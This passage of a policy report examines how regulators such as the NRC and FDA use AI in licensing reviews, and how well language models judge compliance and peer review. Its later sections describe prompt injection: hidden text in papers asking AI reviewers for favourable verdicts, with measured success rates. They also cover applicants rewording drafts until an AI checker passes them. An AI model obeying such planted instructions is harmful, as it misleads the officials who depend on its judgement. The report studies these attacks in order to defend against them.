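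The NRC's own AI tool, SimplifAI, dates from 2025. Staff use it through "companions", each with fixed instructions, selected documents and ready-made questions for one kind of review. The agency says these support professional judgement rather than replace it. The NRC has tried SimplifAI on an application for a uranium enrichment plant. Reviewers also use Microsoft's Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents. For 2026, the agency planned to test AI agents and to use AI in acceptance reviews, which are checks on whether an application is complete enough to examine.

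In June 2026 the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Reviews have taken less time than planned. The table uses the schedules in the NRC's December 2025 page *Licensing Efficiencies*. "Resources" are mainly staff time.

| Review | Planned | Actual | Time saved | Resources saved against the estimate |
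|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1 | 21 months | 18 months | 14% | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 months | 10 months | 29% | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor | 22 months | 21 months | 5% | 13% |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant | 14 months | 10 months | 29% | 29% |
| NuScale US460 | 24 months | 22 months | 8% | 8% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 | 27 months | 18 months | 33% | 11% |

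The Kemmerer review finished a third sooner but took only a ninth less work, so a faster decision is a poor guide to how many staff an agency can do without. The Hermes 2 review saved the most work because the NRC reused environmental information from its review of Hermes 1, a very similar reactor. AI was not the reason, since the NRC issued the permit in November 2024, before SimplifAI existed.

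### Three changes at once

Neither agency's record can show how many staff AI replaced, because each agency lost staff, took on new deadlines or priorities, and adopted AI tools at about the same time. In Elsa's first full quarter at the FDA, staff left en masse and the agency missed more deadlines. That result is consistent with Elsa being useless or with it having prevented a much worse delay.

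The NRC made even more changes at once. It began drafting its safety evaluations earlier, narrowed the questions it sends to its advisory committee, and told staff to plan reviews at least 15% shorter and cheaper. Such changes can save a lot of time without AI. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, cite earlier NRC improvements that cut staff hours by 35% and schedules by 40% for some decisions about operating reactors.

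Review speed also doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. If a tired reviewer overlooks a danger in a drug or a reactor, or a faulty summary omits it, the mistake may take years to discover.

An agency could run a better test cheaply by giving the tool to some review teams, chosen at random, a few months before the others and logging the hours each team spent on the same tasks. Greenstone and colleagues were able to estimate the effect of China's automatic air monitors because cities switched to them on different days. The FDA lost the chance to make that kind of comparison when it released Elsa to the whole agency on one morning.

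### A licensing chapter in one day

Applicants have AI tools too. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced a demonstration with the company Everstar (Department of Energy, 2026). The department approves experimental reactors under its own rules, but a company that later wants to sell the design needs an NRC licence, which requires different documents. Everstar's tool, Gordian, converted a preliminary safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into the NRC's format. It produced 208 pages in one day, compared with the four to six weeks a team would typically need.

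The tool works from source documents that it has to cite. Experts wrote instructions for each step, including checks of its own output, and an expert reviewed the finished text. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the 208 pages were one chapter of an application, and that the expert compared them to a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. It also reports that the tool had some trouble telling a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating range. This is a serious confusion in a licence because an operator may leave the normal range for a while but must not cross a safety limit.

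The one-day figure also excludes the expert's review, so it is another measure of the time taken by a single task. Still, a usable first draft in a day is a large gain for the applicant. The tool also listed information that was missing from its sources, and if applicants fill such gaps before they file, the NRC will have fewer questions to ask.

This kind of conversion may soon become common. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from the Energy and War Departments' reactor projects, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must identify every difference between the test reactor and the commercial one that could affect safety. An AI tool that converts the old document faithfully could carry over a statement that is true of the test reactor but not of the commercial one, and NRC staff would have to catch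 the error.

### Argonne's projection

The largest estimate of what AI could save comes from Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), the Argonne researchers who cited the NRC's earlier improvements. Their paper, *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, projects that reviewing a new reactor design would take 65% less time and that costs, nearly all of them labour, would fall by 50–77%. Argonne National Laboratory's *Modernizing nuclear licensing to expedite advanced reactor deployment* describes the system as a future one.

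Much of a reactor review consists of formal questions. The NRC sends a *request for additional information*, the applicant answers, and each round usually takes 60 to 90 days. Dave and colleagues propose letting the regulator's AI agent and the applicant's AI agent settle the simpler questions directly, through a shared channel that records every message. A person at the NRC would have to approve any formal request.

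To estimate the saving, they assume 4,000 questions, about as many as the NRC asked in its review of an earlier NuScale design, and calculate:

**Hours left = number of questions × hours per question × (1 − share of the work that AI replaces)**

They sort the questions into four types, using an AI model's classification of 1,236 documents from NRC files. The last column of the table gives the range from their cautious scenario to their optimistic one.

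| Type of question | Share of questions | Hours per question | Share of all hours | Work that AI replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine facts | 12% | 2 | Under 1% | 70–98% |
| Standard analysis | 24% | 12 | 3% | 63–92% |
| Complex engineering | 57% | 120 | 77% | 53–80% |
| New methods | 7% | 240 | 20% | 40–65% |

Without AI, the questions take roughly 355,000 hours and cost $89 million at $250 an hour. The researchers estimated the shares in the last column from studies of consultants, programmers and office workers, and nobody measured them in a nuclear review.

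Dave and colleagues built a working pilot and ran it on a mock application for monitoring software. In one exchange, the two agents settled two rounds of questions in under two minutes. The questions were requests for settings and test results that the applicant already had, and such requests account for very few of the hours. About 80% of the projected saving comes from complex engineering questions, which the pilot did not show AI handling. When it reached a harder problem, missing validation reports, the regulator's agent drafted a formal request and stopped, as its designers intended.

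The percentages also depend on the baseline. The paper compares its result with 42 months and $89 million, but *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a slide deck from May 2026, compares the same 15 months and $28 million with seven years and $500 million. The $500 million is what NuScale spent on its whole application, which took 2 million hours of work. Saving 77% of the hours spent on questions would save about 270,000 hours, or 14% of that total. Those hours include both the regulator's and the applicant's work, so the 77% figure does not mean that the NRC could do without 77% of its reviewers.

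The 15-month estimate depends on enough specialists remaining to approve what the agents write. In the model, people can review 3 drafts a day on new methods and 12.5 on complex engineering. If departures halved those rates, the same equations would give almost 20 months, which is past the 18-month deadline that the researchers say their system would meet.

Dave and colleagues also calculate results for a case much closer to the present situation, in which each side uses AI only for its own drafting and the formal exchange of letters stays as it is. The cost saving then falls to between 17% and 38%, and the review takes 21 months.

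### When applicants file more

A tool that makes drafting easier also makes it easier to file more documents. In 2025 Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the startup Atomic Canyon announced a project similar to Everstar's, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critical study, lists AI labs, reactor suppliers and plant operators among those that have proposed generating licensing documents with language models.

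Faster drafting gives applicants an incentive to submit longer filings and more of them, though they will not necessarily do so. An applicant that can produce a chapter in a day may answer a narrow question with 200 pages, or apply for five variants of a design instead of one. The NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors, but GAO attributes this to policymakers' interest in nuclear power.

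The staffing formula shows how much growth an agency could absorb. The NRC aims to review a licence renewal in under 14,000 hours. Suppose it receives ten applications a year at 14,000 hours each, and AI saves its reviewers a fifth of that time. People still examine every application, so the flag rate is 100% and there are no cleared cases to audit. The AI system takes 18,000 staff hours a year, as in the earlier example.

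| Situation | Reviewing (hours) | Running the system (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten applications, by hand | 140,000 | – | 140,000 |
| Ten applications, with AI | 112,000 | 18,000 | 130,000 |
| Eleven applications, with AI | 123,200 | 18,000 | 141,200 |
| Ten applications, each taking 10% longer to review, with AI | 123,200 | 18,000 | 141,200 |

A single extra application cancels the saving, and so does a 10% increase in the reading that each one requires. The agency would still be better off than if it reviewed eleven applications by hand, but it could not cut its staff. With no fixed hours, the limit is easier to state:

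**Growth in work that cancels the saving = 1 ÷ (1 − share of hours saved) − 1**

A 17% saving disappears if the work grows by 20%, a 38% saving if it grows by 61%, and a 77% saving if it grows to a little over four times its old volume.

An agency can handle far more growth in volume if its system clears most cases without a person. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the agency with a 3% flag rate could take in about 130,000 cases before it needed as many staff as it once had for 10,000, compared with only about 22,000 at a 20% flag rate. Growth in volume is therefore a much bigger danger for safety cases, which people will probably keep reading in full, than for chip registers.

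Applicants' tools could also reduce the regulator's work. The Energy Department plans an AI agent that would check a document against NRC guidance before the applicant submits it, much as power companies run their emissions files through EPA's checks. A filing with fewer gaps takes less time to review, even if it is longer.

The NRC has another protection against long filings because it charges applicants by the hour for review. At its full rate of $318, the 1,120 extra hours for one of the longer filings in the table would cost the applicant about $356,000. The discounted rate for advanced reactors, $148, reduces that cost, and with it the incentive to keep filings short, by more than half. Drug companies pay the FDA a flat fee for each application, so extra pages don't increase the fee. A frontier AI regulator that charged flat fees would have the same problem.

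## Tests of language models on compliance judgements

Saving time at the FDA or the NRC is of little use if the AI tools produce wrong judgements. A reviewer can catch an invented citation, like those FDA staff reported from Elsa, by looking it up, but a wrong conclusion about whether a product needs a licence is harder to notice because it looks like a right one. Several research groups have tested how often models reach the right conclusion, mostly using models that newer ones have since surpassed.

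### Classifying goods for export control

Before BIS can decide on an export licence, it has to know which entry of its control list covers the item. Each entry has a code of at least five characters: a digit for the category, a letter for the product group and three digits for the type of item. Officials call the task of finding the right code *commodity classification*.

IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* describes a 2026 trial in which researchers gave sample questions to Claude Opus 4.8, whose only tool was a connection to the text of the federal regulations. The model recognised an Nvidia Vera Rubin board from a picture alone and identified a restricted chipmaking machine from a name the researcher had mistyped. It also converted units correctly and combined the control list with definitions from another part of the rules.

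In one case the model noticed that the figures in the question matched the thresholds of a particular entry, a hint that would be much harder to spot in a real manufacturer's datasheet. IAPS calls the results preliminary and gives no accuracy score. The trial is good evidence that a model can do the task, but it gives little information about how often a model would fail.

IAPS also makes an argument that matters for any regulator hoping to save staff:

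1. The acceptable number of errors in classification is zero.
2. Either the model must make no errors, or a person must review its answers.
3. Checking a classification takes as much effort as making one.
4. Human review of the model's answers therefore saves no labour.
5. To be useful, the model must be at least as reliable as a licensing officer.

The first and last steps set different standards. Licensing officers make mistakes too, so a model could match them without reaching zero errors. Matching the officers is the more workable standard, but BIS would have to measure their error rate first. If that rate were 1%, the model would have to classify about 300 items in a row correctly before BIS could be 95% confident that it was at least as good. Those items would have to be hard, because BIS already knows the codes of goods it sees regularly, and the remaining requests tend to involve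 rare or ambiguous items on which two officers might disagree.

BIS could also relax the first step, since not all errors are equally harmful. If the model wrongly restricts an item, the exporter has good reason to complain, and an officer can then review the decision, but if it wrongly clears one, the exporter may never mention it. Officers could therefore check only the answers that would let goods leave without a licence. This would save some labour even if each check took as long as the original task, but honest exporters would face more delays.

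### When checking is cheaper than doing

The argument depends most on its third step. Suppose a person needs *h* hours to do a task and *c* hours to check the model's answer, and has to redo a share *e* of the answers from scratch:

**Hours per case with full checking = c + e × h**

If checking a model's answer takes as long as doing the task, even a perfect model saves no time. But if a two-hour task takes 15 minutes to check and the person redoes one answer in ten, the average time per task falls to 27 minutes.

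The third step is plausible for export classification. An officer can quickly confirm that an item fits the entry the model chose, but must also check that no other entry fits better, which is most of the work.

A contradiction in a long filing can take much longer to find than to check. The safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Judges*). At two minutes a page, reading 500 pages takes almost 17 hours. Suppose a language model lists ten apparent contradictions, for example that page 40 describes safety tests on the finished model while page 310 dates them to before the end of training. An official who spends ten minutes checking each one needs less than two hours, even if half turn out to be mistaken.

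Confirming that a test is missing can take almost as little work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, has 28 criteria for what a developer should disclose about each test. If a model's review lists the human baseline as missing, the official can search one short summary, or ask the developer to name the page, which leaves most of the checking to the developer.

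These savings apply only to the faults the model reports. As with Elsa's summaries, finding what the model missed means reading the whole document, so the IAPS argument applies again. A regulator can refuse a licence because of one confirmed contradiction, but a model's failure to find any is much weaker grounds for granting the licence. Models will therefore probably help an agency catch bad filings well before they let it approve good ones with fewer people reading them.

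### Judging documents against the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that score loan applicants or select job candidates. Assessing one system's compliance can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500, according to estimates cited in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). *AIReg-Bench* tested whether language models could make part of that assessment from technical documents.

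Real documents of this kind are rarely public, so the researchers had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts about invented systems. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Six people with legal training scored the excerpts' probability of compliance from 1 to 5, with three people scoring each excerpt, and the researchers used the middle score as the right answer.

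The human scores were uncertain. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. One excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786.

The researchers compared ten models' scores with the middle human score using weighted kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement but penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at 0.863 and came within one point of the human score on all but seven excerpts. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.849, and its older o3 mini came last at 0.624.

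The weaker models mostly erred toward leniency, which should worry a regulator. o3 mini gave a higher compliance score than the lawyers did on 54% of excerpts and a lower one on under 2%. Telling GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but also reduced its agreement with the lawyers. Marino and Lane (2026) explain in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that leniency is the worse mistake because once a checker passes a system that breaks the rules, nobody makes the necessary repairs. They add that a checker can make this mistake because the developer left something out, so the information it receives must be complete, current and verifiable.

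*AIReg-Bench* probably makes the task easier than it would be at a regulator. Its documents are machine-generated, each is short and concerns a single article, and the non-compliant ones were generated with an instruction to include a breach. The lawyers found the excerpts plausible, with a median score of 4 out of 5, but the weakness in a real filing may lie in what it omits. However, the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

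*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports on a later challenge, run by the German company regenold, that used newer models and harder questions. It had 110 open questions about the Act, such as whether a company that adapts a supplier's AI system and sells it under its own brand becomes legally responsible as its provider. One expert wrote a reference answer to each question, listing up to five required points, and a second expert reviewed them. The organisers invited about 50 developers, received five assistants built for the purpose, and compared these with three general systems, two of them based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

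The table gives the results for questions asked once, without a follow-up challenge from the user. An answer is fully correct if it makes every required point. The score in the last column falls as a system cites more unnecessary provisions, and 50% means roughly one unnecessary citation for each expected one.

| System | Type | Fully correct answers | Expected references found | Reference conciseness |
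|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | Purpose-built | 90.3% | 95.7% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts from the Act | General | 89.4% | 90.5% | 53.2% |
| Pharos Labs | Purpose-built | 89.1% | 93.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | General | 89.1% | 89.7% | 52.3% |
| Antifragile AI | Purpose-built | 81.2% | 70.8% | 50.9% |
| Anonymous company | Purpose-built | 80.6% | 67.7% | 41.1% |
| Unnamed search-based model | General | 70.9% | 53.6% | 48.9% |
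| Anonymous university laboratory | Purpose-built | 62.7% | 66.0% | 68.2% |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three general systems on the overall score, which counts speed, tone and brevity as well as correctness, and they had almost no advantage on correctness alone. When the organisers added a long conversation and then told each system that its answer might be wrong, GPT-5.5 with excerpts gave more fully correct answers than any purpose-built assistant. An agency that buys a specialist product could easily get a worse tool than a general model given a copy of the law.

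The two winners cited the law more precisely, which affects staffing because a reviewer can check an answer faster with one exact reference than with several loosely related ones. Tone is not a guide to quality, since the judge accepted the tone of over 99% of answers, including those from the weakest systems.

GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and it may have favoured a model from the same company. A human reviewer agreed with all 50 of the judgements sampled, which suggests that it graded the required points reliably. But an answer could make every required point, add an invented one and still count as fully correct. Some failures were also arguable. The most common was answering "not necessarily" where the expert wanted a clear no.

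Documents may not contain evidence of a breach. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes automated checks that apply the Act's requirements to a working AI system. In tests on a chatbot and a text generator, the checks found the same 12 problems as a manual audit by experts. The systems' existing documentation identified none of them. For example, the generator's documents stated that it produced text, but the text lacked the machine-readable mark that the Act requires.

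The chatbot audit took 18 hours of labour instead of 72, a rare direct measurement of staff time. Two systems are too few to establish a general rate. Even if every audit saved 54 hours, an agency would need about 333 audits a year to offset the 18,000 fixed hours assumed in the earlier examples.

### Reading safety frameworks and safety cases

Frontier developers publish frameworks for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found many commitments so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had kept them. This vagueness makes it hard to test a language model's grades of the frameworks, because experts can reasonably disagree about the right grade.

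Comparing two versions of a framework is a more definite task. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, had Claude trace 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For each one, the model judged whether the substance had changed, whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, and whether the developer's own account of the revision disclosed the change. Zhu then measured the consistency of these judgements, again using Krippendorff's alpha. The last row covers only cases where a coder had to choose between disclosed, partly disclosed and undisclosed.

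| Judgement | Agreement between three runs of one model | Agreement of two other Claude models with Zhu's final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Did the commitment change in substance? | 0.92–0.94 | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| What happened to it (kept, strengthened, weakened, removed)? | 0.90–0.91 | 0.92 |
| Did the developer disclose the change? | 0.76–0.80 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

Scores below 0.667 are conventionally considered too low even for tentative conclusions. The models were reliable about what had changed but less reliable about whether a vague announcement had covered it. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the last column partly measures how well the models followed Zhu's reading.

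Zhu's procedure provides real values for the staffing formula. After the first pass, Zhu examined 244 of the 710 entries, a flag rate of 34%, and spot-checked 45 of the rest, which led to one change. In later rounds of checking, Zhu re-read 249 entries, and 92 of those once more. That makes 630 readings, nearly as many as the 710 needed to read every entry once. Each reading was probably much quicker than starting from scratch, because every entry quoted both versions word for word. A regulator could also do most of this validation once and then rely on a smaller sample.

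The task would be useful to a regulator. Zhu found that developers' accounts did not clearly identify 64% of substantive changes, and that three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The EU's AI Office receives each framework update within five business days, so it could run the comparison as updates arrive.

Models match people less closely when the judgement is a matter of degree. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of Japan's AI Safety Institute had five models score how similar pairs of AI safety policy documents were on 15 topics, from 0 to 5. Three experts scored two of the pairs and largely agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. The experts had seen the models' own summaries, so the gap came from how the experts and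 models weighed the same information. All five models were freely available and some were small, so a leading model might do better.

*ES-Trace* (2026) reports a smaller gap. A language model graded developers' disclosures about the ethical sourcing of code-writing models, found in model cards (short published descriptions of a model) and linked documents. On 80 items, the model gave the same grade as a human 69% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 79% of the time. The difference in the study's main measure of agreement was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a substantial difference.

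Full safety cases are the hardest of these documents, and the evidence on them is the weakest. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review safety cases and similar arguments from medicine, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models described some real weaknesses but invented others and made generic comments, and the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a regulator would also need to know what share of the serious flaws a model finds.

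Measuring that share requires experts who agree on what counts as a flaw. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) concerns model-written objections to the claims in a safety case. It cites an earlier study in which two safety experts reviewed such objections by hand and agreed only weakly on their quality, which limits how well a model can score against their judgements.

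Software rules show the same split between structure and context. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) had models check the files that programmers use to test and release software automatically. Agreement was 91% on whether a file was well divided into parts, but only 55% on security and 33% on permissions. A person still had to settle 35% of all criteria.

That is almost the same as Zhu's 34%, though the tasks are very different and the match is a coincidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the agency would need about 89 staff at a flag rate of 35%, instead of 111. Both rates are far above the 3% at which 18 people were enough.

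### Right once and right every time

Most of these tests measure a model's average accuracy, but a regulator also needs to know whether a model that judges one filing correctly will judge a similar one correctly later. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured the difference between average accuracy and this kind of consistency. They tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped the questions into families of four close variants.

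The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average score fell to 85.8%, and the fifth-best model scored 80.5%. Across all 18 models, mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

The questions are not about regulation, so these error rates do not carry over directly. But small error rates add up in the same way when a filing requires many judgements. If a model grades each of 65 criteria correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will make about two mistakes per framework and grade only one framework in seven without a mistake.

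Running the model twice and sending disagreements to a person helps if the errors are random. With 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a 3% error rate, a single run gives 300 wrong answers. Two independent runs would disagree on 582 questions, which staff would settle, and would both be wrong on only nine. But if the model repeats its errors, for example by misreading a chart the same way each time, the two runs agree and all 300 errors go undetected. A regulator could avoid some of these errors by requiring developers to submit the numbers behind every chart as text.

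A second model from another company would be a better check than a second run of the same model, though models trained on similar data may share some mistakes. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models because, in their study, switching models changed the results substantially even with identical instructions.

### Automating both sides

If models become reliable enough, companies could use them to comply with the law as well. O'Keefe and Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that this would make regulation much cheaper. AI agents could test a developer's models, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports and answer the regulator's letters. Some costs would remain, because agents cannot guard a data centre, some safety tests need human participants, and no software can shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release.

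O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that lawmakers could avoid regulating too early by having a law take effect only once software can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an *automatability trigger*. In their example, a law restricts the export of models that would greatly help a novice to engineer a pathogen. It takes effect when the Commerce Secretary finds that an automated system can identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with no more than 1% false alarms and 1% misses.

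The false alarms would be manageable. If 1,000 models a year went through the system and five were dangerous, it would wrongly flag about ten harmless ones, and officials could examine all 15. The limit on misses is much harder to verify. By the same arithmetic as for export classification, the system would need to recognise about 300 dangerous models without a failure to satisfy the Secretary. Far fewer than 300 such models exist, so the trigger might never take effect, or might do so on weak evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous models could also arrive before the software that recognises them.

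O'Keefe and Frazier argue that automated compliance works best when the regulator automates too. A company's agent could query the regulator's system to check whether a plan is legal and get an answer almost at once. The system could keep the company's secrets from human officials unless a dispute arose. It could also help the regulator keep up with the extra filings that AI drafting tools make possible. They still want many government tasks reserved for humans.

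They also propose rewards for companies that properly use an approved compliance tool, such as fewer inspections or a presumption in court that they obeyed the law. Fewer inspections would save staff hours. But a bigger reward gives a company more reason to work towards the tool's approval instead of the safety the tool is supposed to measure. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could adjust their documents to get the result they want.

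A company could get an inadequate safety case past an AI checker without lying or trying to manipulate the model. It could run each draft through the checker, revise whatever the checker criticised, and stop when a draft passed. If the checker wrongly passes 1% of inadequate drafts, and its errors on different drafts are independent, an inadequate safety case has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 rewordings. Real drafts would resemble each other, so the chance would probably be lower, but a developer using AI could easily produce thousands of drafts.

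A regulator could require companies to report every attempt, or could run the final check with a different model that they cannot practise on. With either measure, it still would not know whether the claims in the document are true. EPA can safely let power companies run its checks on their own emissions files because testing teams later measure the same gas with separate instruments. For a safety case, the nearest equivalent is for officials to test the company's AI model themselves, which requires some of a regulator's scarcest staff.

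## AI reviewers that the reviewed party can influence

A developer can rewrite a safety case until an AI checker passes it. Regulators have almost no data on how often applicants try this, but scientific conferences do. In *peer review*, researchers judge one another's papers for conferences and journals, and an acceptance can make a career. Large AI conferences now receive more papers than their reviewers can comfortably handle, so several have tried AI assistance and measured the results.

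### AI feedback and AI reviews at two conferences

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. An AI system read the human reviews and told reviewers where a comment was vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. It did not review the papers itself. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive feedback, and 18,946 of those received it.

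Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. The acceptance rate was 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The system cost about 50 cents per review, but it improved reviews by prompting people to do more work on them, which raises the hours per case in the staffing formula.

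AAAI-26, another large AI conference, went further and gave each of 22,977 papers a complete AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote them all in less than a day for under $1 each, using computing credits that OpenAI donated. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI left every decision to people, according to its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025).

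In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Participants rated the AI reviews worse for exaggerating minor issues and making errors. About half of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered said the AI review had missed something a person would probably have caught. Answering was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented.

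The pilot did not replace any reviewers. AAAI recruited more than 28,000 committee members that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. The pilot shows that AI reviews at this scale are cheap and often useful, but not how many people they could replace.

### Hidden instructions

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found papers containing instructions, hidden from human readers, that asked AI models for a favourable review. Crouse (2025), in *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*, reports 17 such papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. That is a tiny share of all papers, though nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

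Three later studies measured how well such text works. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) tested three small, older models on versions of one medical paper. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models widely used in mid-2025 on 180 medical manuscripts. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 AI papers.

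| Study | Effect of the hidden text |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100%; reviews that found every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5% |
| Tomazini and colleagues | The verdict changed in 84% of 720 cases, ranging from 57% for Claude Opus 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Li and colleagues | Papers with a low score rose to 8 or more out of 10 in 2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 71% for Gemini 3 Flash |

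The 84% figure is a poor guide for a licensing agency because most of the cases behind it involved hidden text asking for a rejection, which no applicant would want. These were the 643 of 720 manuscripts that the models had at first recommended accepting. In the other 77 cases, hidden text turned 58 rejections (75%) into acceptances. When the researchers warned the models to ignore hidden text, the number fell to 31 (40%). Tomazini and colleagues conclude that a warning makes no meaningful difference, but it cut successful manipulation by nearly half in the cases a regulator should worry about. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not repeat the reviews without hidden text to see how many verdicts would have changed anyway.

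After the warning, Claude Opus 4 reported hidden text in almost 99% of the manuscripts, but its verdict still changed in 39%. A regulator's software should therefore stop the review and call an official as soon as it finds such text, instead of asking the model to continue fairly.

Newer models are not always better at resisting manipulation. GPT-5.4 resisted it well, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came out two months later, raised between 63% and 71% of low-scored papers to a high score, depending on the conference. An agency has to test the particular model it plans to use and test it again after each update.

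### Rewriting without hiding anything

A frontier developer would take a big risk by hiding instructions in a filing, because it signs its filings and the hidden text would be lasting evidence of an attempt to deceive. Rewriting a document in a style that AI reviewers rate more highly is much safer, and no conference forbids it.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper and an AI review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper. A single rewrite raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average without improving the science. Repeated rewriting works better. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept the evidence fixed and repeatedly revised only the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. Scores rose by 1.21 points out of ten, and some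 criticisms disappeared even though the weaknesses were still in the paper.

Wang and colleagues also cite a more worrying study, in which researchers edited 133 accepted papers. Some edits broke the link between the evidence and a central claim, while others made only surface changes. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of edit. If the same is true of safety cases, a developer would gain more from polishing its argument than from running a missing test.

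*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, cites evidence that companies revise their public disclosures once they know that software reads them. It advises journals to verify a model's output rather than treat it as a verdict, and to keep the model and its instructions under their own control.

### Reviewing a company with its own model

The FDA's AI tool, Elsa, reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude at its launch, which creates no obvious conflict because Anthropic does not sell drugs. A frontier AI regulator using the same tool would judge Anthropic's filings with Anthropic's own model and OpenAI's filings with a competitor's. The same problem arises with Nvidia, which both sells and verifies AI chips.

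A supplier could in principle train a model to favor its maker, but bias is more likely to arise because models may prefer text like their own, and developers will probably draft their filings with their own models. In an early test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared how models and people chose between two answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought their data were too limited to establish a bias.

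Panickssery, Bowman and Feng provided stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They trained models to recognise their own text, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own text. Both studies used very old models, so the effect sizes may have changed. The rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues fits this pattern, although clearer writing could also explain part of the gain.

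A regulator can check an AI reviewer for favouritism by using software to submit the same filing under different company names, or in versions reworded by different models, and comparing the grades. Testing two hundred such pairs would take a few days of staff time. Any consistent gap would be a reason not to use that reviewer on that company's filings.

Confidentiality is harder to test. AAAI used only suppliers that promised to keep submissions private and not to train on them. Those promises may be enough for a conference paper, but a safety case could describe an unreleased model in detail, and the developer would reasonably object to sending that document to a rival's servers. The agency would have to run the rival's model on government computers.

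### The same mistake in every filing

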